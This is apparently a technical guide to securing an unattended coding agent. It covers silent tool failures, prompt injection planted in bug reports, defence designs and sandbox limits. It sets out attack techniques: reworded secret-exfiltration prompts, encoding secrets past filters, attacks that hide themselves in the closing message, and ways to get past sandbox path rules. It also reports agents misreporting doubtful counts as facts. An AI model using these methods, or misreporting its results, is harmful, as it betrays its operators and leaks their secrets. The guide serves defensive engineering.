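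In a controlled experiment, the agent identified the faulty process in all 15 runs with cuts and in 14 of 15 without them. The cuts raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68, apparently because the agent had to find the answer by another route. On a larger trace with no obvious second route, the agent succeeded in none of five runs with cuts and in three of six without. Those runs are too few to establish how much the cuts reduced accuracy.

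A better method is to cut long output between complete records, save the full output to a file and tell the model where the file is. The harness in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) shows the beginning and end of a long output, with a notice giving its full size and location. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar notice, with advice that depends on which tools the agent has.

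Truncation notices may help more when they suggest how to continue. In the records examined in *TurnCost* (2026), agents narrowed their query in 76.9% of 468 cases after such a notice, and in 44.0% of 50 cases after a bare truncation marker. The notices did not appear at random, so other differences between the cases could explain part of the gap.

Saving output to a file has a drawback too. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on a chemistry simulator that produces very long reports. Agents that read a saved report through an outline computed the correct value about as often as agents shown a shortened report directly, but gave it as their answer less often. The preview should therefore include the facts the task is most likely to need. For the nightly job's test output, those facts are the failing tests' names and error messages.

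### What an empty result means

An empty result can mean that nothing matched, that the caller lacked permission, or that the service could not interpret the request. Joshi's "(completed with no output)" suits a command that had nothing to print. A search that ran correctly but found nothing should return something more specific, such as "0 matching reports", and a refused request should return an error.

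The harness cannot always tell which case applies. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of people by job level. The value `vp` returned 28,417 people and `vice_president` returned none, but both responses had the success code 200. Agents tried a different value in 11 of the 94 test runs that ended with an empty result, and never recovered the missing records. In 41% of the 94 runs, they told the user that no such records existed.

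The tool's author can prevent this by listing the allowed values in the tool's schema. For one filter whose description gave only an example, models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. With the full list in the schema, they made no such mistake in 89 attempts. Across the services tested, invalid values produced an explicit error in all 111 cases where the schema stated the rule, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where only the description stated it. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used for the tests, but the mechanism is plausible because a validator can reject only what the schema excludes.

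Some tools can fail without reporting an error. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect that it missed the right document.

### Successful answers to a different request

An API can also ignore part of a request and still return a large, plausible result. Dip and colleagues call this a silent API failure, meaning that the response has a success code but answers a different request from the one sent.

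Eleven of 15 public research APIs produced at least one silent failure when sent queries with plausible mistakes. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. Three APIs ignored a valid filter when its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 tested for page size returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. These results show that silent failures are easy to trigger, but the tests did not measure how often agents trigger them in ordinary work.

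Nothing in such a response reveals the fault, so the harness has to send further queries. For counts, it can use a simple rule:

```text
count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)
```

Suppose a catalogue has 400 records, of which 120 meet condition A and 45 meet both A and B. A correct API returns 45 for "A and B" and 75 for "A and not B", which add up to 120. An API that ignores B returns 120 for both queries. The harness then gets a sum of 240 instead of 120 and detects that the count is unreliable.

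The harness must repeat the test for every condition. Suppose that the API ignores A instead, and that 60 records meet B. It returns 60 for "A and B", 340 for "A and not B" and 400 for A alone. The first two counts add up to the third, so the test of B passes even though 60 is the wrong answer for "A and B". Testing A exposes the fault, because "A and B" and "not A and B" return 60 each, which adds up to 120, but B alone returns 60. Each condition needs two extra queries, so a request with three conditions needs six.

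### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues built this check into a harness called SilentGuard. If a count fails the check, SilentGuard sends the request and its checks again. If it fails again, SilentGuard removes the number from the result and tells the agent to query differently or answer that it cannot determine the count. SilentGuard accepts only a count that has passed. After rejecting two answers, it records the count as unknown.

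The researchers tested seven open models on 36 counting tasks with a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. They used six kinds of fault, and each recurred on every call, so retrying did not help. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Safeguard | Wrong | Correct | Unknown | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| General caution and permission to abstain | 73.3 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 86.1 |
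| Warning from the count check | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

Permission to abstain and a judge model that could block suspicious results both had almost no effect without evidence that a particular count was wrong. The judge left 70.8% of answers wrong when it saw only the request and response, but 6.1% when it also saw the results of the extra queries.

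When the agents were given only a warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, but most still reported the count they had reason to doubt. Letting them answer "unknown" made the warning far more useful, though the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, that share was at most 4% for every model.

Removing the rejected count from view also mattered. In a version where the harness accepted only checked counts but left the rejected one visible, one model gave wrong answers in 24.8% of runs. Agents often kept changing the query until some count passed the check, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

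Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, made the same mistake. Without a safeguard, they gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs with faults, compared with 0.5% under SilentGuard. A warning was fairly effective for Sol, which still answered wrongly in 11.3% of runs, but not for Terra (53.9%) or Luna (63.2%). Telling the models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but they then answered only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks correctly. The check therefore works better in the harness than in the prompt. The models ran on the internal platform of the biotechnology company Genentech, whose policy prevents the release of the logs.

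### Results on real APIs

SilentGuard helped less on nine real APIs, where Dip and colleagues gave the seven open models documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% without a safeguard to 21.3% with SilentGuard, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

A much simpler check, which rejects any request with a parameter that the API does not document, did just as well by itself, leaving 21.0% of answers wrong. The error lists the allowed parameters, so the agent can often correct its request. This check is worth adding first because it needs only a list of parameter names and no extra queries.

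Most of the remaining errors involved APIs that put filters inside a search string, such as NCBI's `human[orgn]`. The parameter check treats the whole string as the value of one valid parameter, so it can't detect errors in the filters.

The parameter check also misses values written in the wrong format. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, every answer was wrong with this check alone. When SilentGuard also changed the filter's value to see whether the count changed, wrong answers fell to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct, and the agent abstained on the rest.

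### The cost of withholding an answer

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. Dip and colleagues estimated its effect if a quarter of runs had one of the tested faults. An unguarded agent would answer 90% of tasks, with 24.6% of its answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67%, with 3.3% wrong. Out of 100 tasks, SilentGuard would lose about three correct answers and avoid about 20 wrong ones. That is worthwhile for a job whose results trigger further actions, but less attractive if faults are rare or a person checks every answer.

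Automatic repair, which recalculated a failed count by another route, looked better at first, getting 57.3% of the original faulted tasks right and only 3.0% wrong. A later test ran the harness without a model on six new kinds of fault. Out of 216 cases, automatic repair gave 102 wrong answers and labelled 49 of those answers as verified. SilentGuard gave 53 wrong answers, all from faults its check could not detect.

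The count check misses any error that affects all its queries consistently. For example, if a filter for `tumor` also matched `tumor-adjacent`, the filtered count would be too high, but the counts with and without the filter would still add up.

The check can also reject a correct answer. If five of the 120 records in the earlier example have no value for B, some databases will return 45 and 70, which add up to only 115. A live database may change between queries, and an API that ignores "not" will fail the check even when the original count is right.

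Repeating a request works better than withholding when a fault clears quickly. On multi-step tasks where only the first call failed, sending every call twice succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so a harness should do this only for requests that change nothing.

### Information lost before it reaches the agent

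A tool can return the right number of records but leave out an important field. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. They used a language model to compare documentation, websites and code and suggest possible failures. They then reviewed by hand 198 test cases covering 15 databases and other resources, and confirmed 91 failures.

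Of these, 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper, the program that presents an API to the agent as a tool. Most of the others came from the underlying resource or the agent's interpretation. Because the researchers selected cases where they already suspected a problem, 91 out of 198 is not a typical failure rate.

Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The API for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, returned quality scores for genomes, but the wrapper dropped them, so the agent could not tell a good genome from a poor one. A search of EMDB, which holds more than 61,000 molecular structures, returned at most 1,000 records. For some clinical trials, the tool returned success and an empty list of outcomes, while the website showed that nobody had posted results.

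In these tests, the agent generally reported obvious failures such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a result might be incomplete. A team can repair its own wrapper by comparing a few of the wrapper's results with the raw API response and restoring useful fields the wrapper left out. If the API itself lacks a field or limits the number of records, the wrapper should include that limitation in every affected result.

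### Checking the nightly job's bug reports

The nightly job needs all bug reports received since the previous run. The team could have its tool server call the following script. The script assumes that the tracker returns a total and a list of reports, and that the tracker writes all dates in the same UTC format.

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# list-reports SINCE: fetch new bug reports and check the list
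set -uo pipefail
since=$1
dir=$(mktemp -d /srv/nightly/logs/reports.XXXXXX) || exit 1
fail() { jq -n --arg cause "$1" '{status: "error", cause: $cause}'; exit 1; }
get() {
  curl --fail --silent --show-error --max-time 60 --get "${@:2}" \
    https://tracker.example/api/reports > "$dir/$1" 2> "$dir/error" \
    || fail "$(tail -n 1 "$dir/error")"
}

# 1. Ask for the new reports, the older ones and all of them.
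get new.json --data-urlencode "created_from=$since"
get old.json --data-urlencode "created_before=$since"
get all.json

# 2. Check that the answers agree and the list is complete.
jq -es --arg since "$since" '
  .[0] as $new | .[1] as $old | .[2] as $all
  | $new.total + $old.total == $all.total
    and ($new.reports | length) == $new.total
    and all($new.reports[]; .created >= $since)' \
  "$dir/new.json" "$dir/old.json" "$dir/all.json" > /dev/null \
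  || fail "report list failed its consistency check and was withheld"

# 3. Show up to 20 whole records and the path to the rest.
jq --arg full "$dir/new.json" '{
  status: (if .total == 0 then "empty" else "ok" end),
  total, shown: ([.total, 20] | min), full_output: $full,
  reports: [.reports[:20][] | {id, created, title}]
}' "$dir/new.json"
```

Suppose the tracker holds 1,400 reports, 12 of them new. If the tracker ignores `created_from`, the script gets 1,400 "new" reports and 1,388 older ones, which do not add up to 1,400. If the tracker parses both dates incorrectly and returns nothing, the sum is zero instead of 1,400, so the script does not treat the fault as a night with no new reports.

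The length test catches a tracker that returns only its first page. If that happens on busy nights, the team should extend the script to fetch the remaining pages. A report that arrives between two queries can cause a false alarm, so the tool server should rerun the script once before it passes on a consistency error.

After a second failure, the agent should answer `cannot_determine` and give the cause. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sets a useful standard. An agent abstains properly if it reports that a necessary tool failed or clearly labels the parts of its work that it could not verify. Using another tool and presenting the result as complete does not count.

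## Attack experiments: instructions hidden in tool results

The checks in `list-reports` can confirm that the nightly agent has received every new bug report, but not that the reports are safe to read. Anyone who can write to the tracker can file a complete, well-formed report that includes instructions for the agent, and a tracker that is working correctly will deliver it.

### Why a bug report can steer an agent

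The nightly agent reads strangers' bug reports in the same context as the maintainer's task. The harness marks which text came from a tool, and vendors train their models to prioritize the maintainer's instructions, but a model can still confuse a request to carry out with material to work on.

The judgement is harder because the nightly agent has to follow some of the instructions in bug reports to do its job. A good report lists the steps that reproduce the fault, often as commands, so an attacker only needs to make a harmful step look like one of them.

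*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) lists three conditions that together allow a leak: the agent holds something confidential, it reads text that outsiders can write, and it has a tool that can send data out. The agent in the nightly job reads strangers' reports and can post comments, so it meets all three conditions if its commands can read the server's settings.

### What the closing message leaves out

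A user who is present may notice an attack when the agent mentions something nobody asked for. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, used a judge model to measure how often the agent's final response revealed the attacker's action. They ran 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks.

Whether the response disclosed a successful attack depended largely on what the agent did last. In 71% of disclosed attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's action last. In 68% of undisclosed attacks, the agent returned to the user's task before responding, and the response described that task.

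Lee and colleagues then wrote an attack that steers the agent back to its original work. On Llama 3.3 70B it succeeded in 32% of runs, about the same as an earlier attack that forges chat messages. But the agent hid the new attack in 24% of all runs, compared with 2.6% for the earlier one.

An agent that returns to its task is the worst case for the nightly job, because neither `check-pr` nor the closing message would reveal the attack. With nobody watching, the attacker can also try again the next night with different wording.

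### Obvious attacks and reworded ones

Rahman and Kim gave an agent a fake secret, a rule to send it only to one trusted server, and a web page to summarise. The agent then made a single decision, either to answer or to call a tool that recorded what it would have sent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret when given a clean page and leaked it when given the attacker's page.

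GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of openly worded attack in all 200 trials. The researchers then tried to get the same leak with different wording, for example by presenting the secret as a value that a routine request had to include, or by giving the attacker's server a name similar to the trusted one. These reworded attacks succeeded against GPT-4o at rates from 0% to 100%. Rewording substantially raised the success rate on five of the six models tested.

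Removing the confidentiality rule changed little. The reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the rule and 38.1% without it, a gap smaller than the usual difference between two identical runs. The model apparently treated the request as part of its task rather than as a request to leak confidential information, so the rule didn't affect its response.

Small changes in wording greatly affected whether an attack worked. Five paraphrases of one effective attack had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. Inventing a new pretext was much harder, and thirteen new pages failed in all 130 trials. The main danger is therefore that attackers will reuse and adjust a text that already works.

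GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiment covers one decision rather than a whole run. The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, where they failed in all 48 valid trials. The researchers could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else made the difference.

### Defences that change the text

The cheapest defences leave the model alone and change what it reads. A harness can put markers around tool results (delimiters), add an instruction to ignore commands inside them, or repeat the user's task after each result. A detector, usually a small classifier, can block results that look like attacks. The table shows how often Lee and colleagues' new attack succeeded against each, as a percentage of runs:

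| Defence | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 32 | 38 | 48 |
| Delimiters | 56 | 37 | 36 | 48 |
| Instruction to ignore commands | 57 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| Repeating the user's task | 41 | 17 | 18 | 36 |
| Detector that blocks results | 12 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Delimiters had almost no effect, and the instruction clearly helped only Gemini. Both defences did better in *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), which put attacks into the tickets, alerts and logs that a network operator's agent reads. Three small models took an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks without a defence, 25.6% with a safety instruction and 18.3% with marked text. Half of those attacks were deliberately obvious, which may explain the difference, since a defence that stops only obvious attacks would do well on such a test.

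An instruction can work if it is broad enough, but it is easy to get wrong. When Rahman and Kim listed the forbidden ways of passing on the secret and added that the agent must not transmit it "in any form", reworded attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 0 of 120 trials. With the same list but without those three words, 48.8% of the attacks succeeded.

The detector did best in the table, but it can also block text the agent needs. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) ran a detector on AgentDojo with three models. Attack success fell from 30.5% to 6.0%, but the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack also fell, from 54.0% to 33.2%. Rahman and Kim used GPT-4o mini as the detector, and it flagged all 80 attack pages and none of the clean ones. They had told it exactly what kind of attack to look for, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

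Bug reports are hard for any detector to classify because legitimate ones contain commands, and a report about a security fault may quote an attack to document it.

A harness can also remove text that people can't see. A maintainer reads a bug report as a formatted page, while the agent may receive the source, including HTML comments and invisible characters. Removing these takes little effort and lets a person who checks the report see what the agent saw. It doesn't stop instructions in visible text, which did work in Rahman and Kim's tests. Instructions hidden in HTML failed on all three models they tried, even the weakest.

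Reducing each result to the fields the task needs goes further, because a field that accepts only a date or a version number can't hold a paragraph of instructions. `list-reports` already gives the agent only the number, date and title of each report. But a title is free text, and the agent has to open the full report to understand the fault.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

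Vendors and researchers also train models to treat instructions in tool results as data. SecAlign, a defence published in 2025, does this by fine-tuning. Rahman and Kim tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with it. The untrained model followed a simple planted command in all 20 trials, and the SecAlign model in none. But the reworded attacks still extracted the secret from the SecAlign model 32.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% or 38.8% for the untrained model, depending on whether the page arrived in a separate channel. Given the variation between runs, these three figures are too close to rank. SecAlign's designers trained it for text tasks, not for an agent with tools, and the test shows that its protection did not carry over.

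The newest commercial models do much better on their vendors' tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures for earlier Claude models show how much a result depends on the test:

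| Model and test | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.5 in a browser, adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, general test by Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
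| Opus 5, the same general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 in a browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates of up to 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Anthropic published the browser figures for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from that model's system card. The last three rows come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

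Opus 4.5 is listed at 63% in one row and 1.4% in another, and both can be right. The 63% is the share of cases in which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, in a different setting and with extra safeguards around the model. A team that reads only the 1.4% figure could badly underestimate an attacker who has time to make many attempts.

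If each attempt in the first row had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.

The coding result is the most relevant to the nightly job and the most encouraging, but it covers a limited environment and a particular set of attacks. The agent reads new text from strangers every night, so the team should look for the attack success rate after many attempts, not after one.

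### Why fixed tests look safer

A fixed test uses the same attack texts against every defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, changes the text and tries again. Fixed tests are easier to repeat and their results are easier to compare, but a defence can pass one by matching its wording.

Rahman and Kim showed this with their own defence, a filter that searched outgoing data for the secret. It blocked the secret in plain form. When the attack had the agent encode the secret first, 50.0% of attempts succeeded, compared with 56.7% without the filter. The researchers then updated the filter to undo the encodings they had used, and the rate fell to zero. With three new encodings, it rose to 33.3%, because one of the three worked every time. Scanning the agent's comments for passwords before posting them has the same weakness.

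Lim and colleagues replayed attacks that an optimiser had developed against a defence called Progent. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the standard attack had got past Progent in 3% to 10% of cases, depending on the kind of task. The optimised attacks succeeded in 10% to 12%.

The researchers' own defence, SPILLWAY, stopped all 389 of these attacks. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody had optimised the attacks against SPILLWAY and the researchers had used four of them while writing its rules. In two further sets of attacks, also developed against other targets, 1.4% and 0% succeeded. A proper adaptive test would let an attacker optimise attacks against SPILLWAY itself.

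### Checking the action

Because a model will sometimes follow planted text, a harness can check what the agent tries to do. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that is never given tool results. Task Shield also checks actions, using a model to judge whether each proposed call serves the user's task. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of their new attack to between 4% and 20%, depending on the model. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 88% left no trace in the final response, compared with 67% with no defence.

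A check that relies on a model can make a model's mistakes, and it takes time. Lim and colleagues compared several designs on the standard AgentDojo attack. The percentages are averages over three models and four kinds of task:

| Defence | How it decides | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.5 | 54.0 |
| MELON | Reruns the work with the user's task masked, to see if the agent makes the same calls | 9.4 | 52.6 |
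| Progent | A model writes rules for the task and a program enforces them | 3.1 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | Compares each call with a plan | 1.6 | 46.0 |
| ROPE | A model chooses which sources the task may use, and a program checks each value's origin | 0.5 | 39.5 |
| SPILLWAY | A program checks where each action would go | 0.0 | 52.2 |

Before the model reads a tool result, SPILLWAY records the addresses and account names from fields that software fills in, such as an email's sender field. When the agent later tries to send something, SPILLWAY allows only destinations that the user named or that were recorded in this way. It therefore refuses an address that appeared only where an author can write anything, such as an email's body. A second component removes passages that look like instructions and keeps a copy of them.

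A local model may reconsider refused calls, since some are legitimate, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. In one test without the removal step, that model approved a payment to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. With the removal step, SPILLWAY found the account number in its copy of the removed text and refused the payment without consulting the model.

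The removal rules include the exact format of AgentDojo's standard attack, so the result looks better than it would against attacks in other formats. But in a separate test with one model, the destination check stopped every attack even without the removal step. The removal rules mainly helped agents finish their work.

SPILLWAY would miss the attack on the nightly job because the agent would post the server's settings as a comment on the team's own tracker, which is a legitimate destination. Lim and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the destination of an action and not the content sent there. A list of permitted servers has the same gap when one of those servers shows comments to the public.

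#### Approval from a separate record

Some planted text claims that someone has already approved a change, without giving any command. In *NetInjectBench*, tickets and messages cited approvals from managers, emergency authorisations and updated procedures, all false. Shayoni and colleagues compared two ways to stop the agent from acting on these claims. Blocking the configuration tool cut unsafe actions to 5%, but it also blocked every change that somebody really had approved. Their policy gate looked up the approval in a separate system and checked that it covered the same tool, device, change and time. The gate allowed no unsafe action in 240 attacks and let all the approved changes through.

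This works only if attackers can't edit the approval records, and the researchers assumed they couldn't. For the nightly job, the wrapper could keep a file of permitted exceptions that only the maintainer can change. Writing "the maintainer has agreed" in a bug report would then have no effect on what the harness allows.

#### Right action, wrong value

An attack may work without changing which actions the agent takes. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the agent does what the user wanted but takes one value, such as an account number, from text the attacker wrote. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 93% of 144 cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 58% with GPT-4o. Defences that look for unexpected actions did poorly with Qwen, and MELON still let 79% of the attacks through.

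The paper's own defence, AuthorityFlow, sets in advance which sources may supply which values. For a payment, the account number may come from the stored record of the payee but not from a note on an old transaction. AuthorityFlow then traces each value in a proposed tool call to its source and blocks the call if that source isn't allowed to supply it. With Qwen, attack success fell to 9%, and the agent completed 83% of ordinary tasks, down from 90% without a defence.

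In the nightly job, a report might accurately describe a fault and recommend an attacker's package that fixes it. The agent would add the package to fix the fault. `check-pr` would reject the changed package settings, but it runs after the agent has finished, so it can't undo the harm if the agent installed the package to test its fix.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The strictest defences keep all outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known example. One model writes a program from the user's request alone. An interpreter then runs the program using a form of information-flow control, tracking where each value came from and checking whether it may go where the program is about to send it.

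A simpler version for the nightly job keeps the separation and leaves out the tracking:

1. A planner writes the night's steps from the maintainer's task: run the tests, fetch the reports, match a report to a failing test, fix that fault and open a pull request. The planner may be a model, or the team can write the steps once by hand. No report has arrived yet, so none can influence the steps.
2. Ordinary code runs the tests, saves the names of those that fail and fetches the reports.
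3. A second model, the reader, receives one report and the list of failing tests. It has no tools and no credentials, and it may only return the number of the matching test, or 0 if none matches.
4. Code looks up the number in its own list and discards anything else the reader wrote.
5. An editing agent receives the name of the test and the repository, but not the report, and writes a fix.
6. Code opens the pull request from the branch that the wrapper chose at the start.

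The following script carries out the third and fourth steps. It assumes that the team has written `ask-reader`, which sends the two files to a model without offering it any tools:

```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
# read-report REPORT FAILING: print the failing test a report describes
set -uo pipefail
report=$1     # file with the text of one bug report
failing=$2    # file with the names of failing tests, one per line

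n=$(timeout 2m /srv/nightly/ask-reader "$report" "$failing") || exit 1
[[ $n =~ ^(0|[1-9][0-9]{0,3})$ ]] \
  || { echo "reader gave an unusable answer" >&2; exit 1; }
if [ "$n" -eq 0 ]; then exit 0; fi

name=$(sed -n "${n}p" "$failing")
[ -n "$name" ] || { echo "reader chose a missing test" >&2; exit 1; }
printf '%s\n' "$name"
```

Even if the attacker's report entirely convinces the reader, the reader can't run a command or post a comment. If it writes the attacker's text in its answer, the script rejects the answer. The error messages don't repeat what the reader wrote, so the text can't reach another agent through the log either. The attacker can only influence which failing test the agent works on.

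The design makes the job less useful. The editing agent never learns what the reporter saw, which may be the best clue to the cause, and the job can't handle a fault that no test detects. The editing agent still reads source files, package documentation and test output, so outsiders who wrote any of that could hide instructions in it.

Tests of such designs show the same trade-off. Rahman and Kim tested a basic split between a planner and a reader on Llama 3.1 8B. None of 80 reworded attacks succeeded, and the agent produced a good summary of nine out of ten clean pages. Summarising suits the design unusually well because the plan is the same whatever the page contains. Wang and colleagues tested agents that had to act on what they read. On Qwen3.6-27B, CaMeL let through 0.7% of attacks, but the agent completed 44% of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as without a defence.

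Full tracking would let the team relax the split a little. The interpreter could label the report's text as external and the server's settings as secret. It could then allow the report's text into the pull request description but keep anything secret out of comments. Encoding the secret would not help the attacker, because the label stays with the value in every form.

### What to do when a detector raises an alarm

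The harness can pass on a suspicious result with a warning, withhold it, or stop the run. The choice matters more in an unattended run because nobody can read the text and decide whether it is safe.

Anthropic chose warnings for auto mode, and each one reminds the agent to keep to what the user asked. When a subagent finishes, Claude Code's classifier similarly reviews everything it did and, if something looks wrong, adds a warning before the results that go to the main agent. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still has the text. But when the text does contain an attack, the agent can still read it, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often a warned agent follows it. When tools returned wrong counts, most agents that received only a warning still repeated the number they had reason to doubt.

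Withholding the text protects the agent better, but the amount withheld affects how much work the agent can do. On AgentDojo under attack, agents completed 23% of their tasks with the detector that blocked suspicious results and 47% with SPILLWAY, which removes only the passages that match its rules. Removing less text explains only part of that difference, because SPILLWAY has other components and its rules relied on prior knowledge of the attack's format. The amount withheld also matters for a tracker with public comments. If the harness withholds a whole report because of one suspicious comment, an attacker can hide a genuine report from the agent by posting such a comment on it.

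The harness should tell the agent that it withheld something. Otherwise an agent that receives no reports may conclude that there were none, as happened with empty search results.

Stopping the run makes the attack visible at once and prevents further harm. But it also lets anyone who can post a bug report stop the nightly job every night. Even without an attacker, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate reports would stop the job on about 11% of nights when 12 new reports arrive.

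The nightly job can avoid most of this by treating suspicious text differently from suspicious behaviour by the agent, since anyone can produce suspicious text but suspicious behaviour is a sign that an attack may be working.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The detector flags one report or comment | Withhold that text, continue with the rest and list it for the maintainer |
| The detector flags most of the night's reports | Stop and report it, because the detector has broken or someone is flooding the tracker |
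| The detector does not run | Stop, because nobody has screened the reports |
| The agent tries to read credentials or send data to an unknown address | Stop at once and send an alert, even if the harness blocked the attempt |

The maintainer needs the original text to judge an alarm, so the harness should save it in a directory that no agent can read. Otherwise, if the next night's agent opens the log to find out why the last run stopped, it will read the same attack.

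## Sandboxes and credentials: documented limits, tests and reported attacks

Detectors miss some planted instructions, and models follow some of those. A sandbox and narrow credentials limit the harm an agent can do when it follows one, as well as the harm from mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder.

### What a sandbox has to limit

For the nightly job, a sandbox has to cover four things:

- **Files.** Commands should write only in the job's copy of the repository and should not read the server's settings or login keys.
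- **Network.** Commands should reach only the servers the task needs.
- **Credentials.** Commands should not receive keys that only the harness or the wrapper needs.
- **Processes.** Commands should not stop other programs or read their memory, where a key may sit.

A gap in one limit can undo another. Suppose the team hides the server's login keys but leaves the network open. Joshi points out that hiding secrets is then the only protection against sending them out, so one forgotten copy in a backup file is enough to leak them. A command can also use some keys without reading them. An SSH agent is a background program that holds login keys and uses them on request, so a command that can contact it can log in to another server even if the key file is hidden. Closing the network prevents that login.

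### Profiles, containers and virtual machines

The three common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in what they share with the host, the machine they run on.

| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system profile | The kernel, the files and usually the user account | A missing rule exposes the real files |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders or sockets the team mounts | A kernel flaw or a careless mount exposes the host |
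| Virtual machine | The hardware, through a hypervisor, and any shared folders | It takes more memory and time to start |

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file or a connection, and a profile tells it which requests to refuse. A container gives commands their own view of files and processes. Its protection disappears if the team mounts the socket that controls the container service, because a command can then start a new container with access to the whole host. A virtual machine runs its own kernel.

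None of these sandboxes isolates outside services. If two virtual machines use the same build cache or repository token, one can still affect the other.

### Defaults in Codex and Claude Code

`codex exec` starts in a read-only sandbox unless the script chooses another mode. The details below come from OpenAI's *Codex* documentation as of March 2026.

| Codex mode | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
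| `read-only` | Commands can read but not write | Off |
| `workspace-write` | Commands can write in the project and in temporary folders such as `/tmp`, but not in `.git`, `.agents` or `.codex` | Off unless the team turns it on |
| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox limit | Open |

These limits mostly cover file writes and network access. The team should assume that commands can read other files on the machine unless it has also restricted reads. Codex enforces the limits on macOS with Seatbelt, the system's built-in mechanism for sandbox profiles. On Linux, it uses the kernel features Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls.

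Anthropic added a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands in October 2025. At release, users had to turn it on. Sandboxed commands could read most of the machine, write only in the working folder and reach the internet only through a proxy that checked a list of permitted domains. Claude Code could ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox unless users set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. For the nightly job, the team should explicitly set both the option that turns on the sandbox and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` in `settings.json`, then test them on the installed version.

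### Ways around a file rule

A sandbox profile usually matches a file's path, not the file itself. If it denies reading `/home/nightly/keys/token` but allows renaming, a command can move the file into the project and read it there. If the profile also blocks renaming the file, the command can rename the `keys` folder and read the file at its new path. Joshi therefore recommends denying the creation, renaming and removal of both the hidden path and its parent folders, even if the path doesn't exist yet. Joshi believes this rule is sound but has not confirmed it as a whole.

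A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, can also get past a path rule if someone created it earlier. A command may not need to break out of the sandbox if it can write a startup file or Git hook that another program later runs outside it. Codex protects `.git` for this reason.

Limits on commands also don't cover tools that run inside the harness. The profile applies when the agent runs `cat`, because the harness starts a new process, but the harness's own file-reading tool opens files with the harness's rights. Crewroom failed this item on Joshi's checklist because the login files it was supposed to hide were still visible to at least one built-in tool. A team can prevent this by running the whole harness in a container or applying the same rules to every tool.

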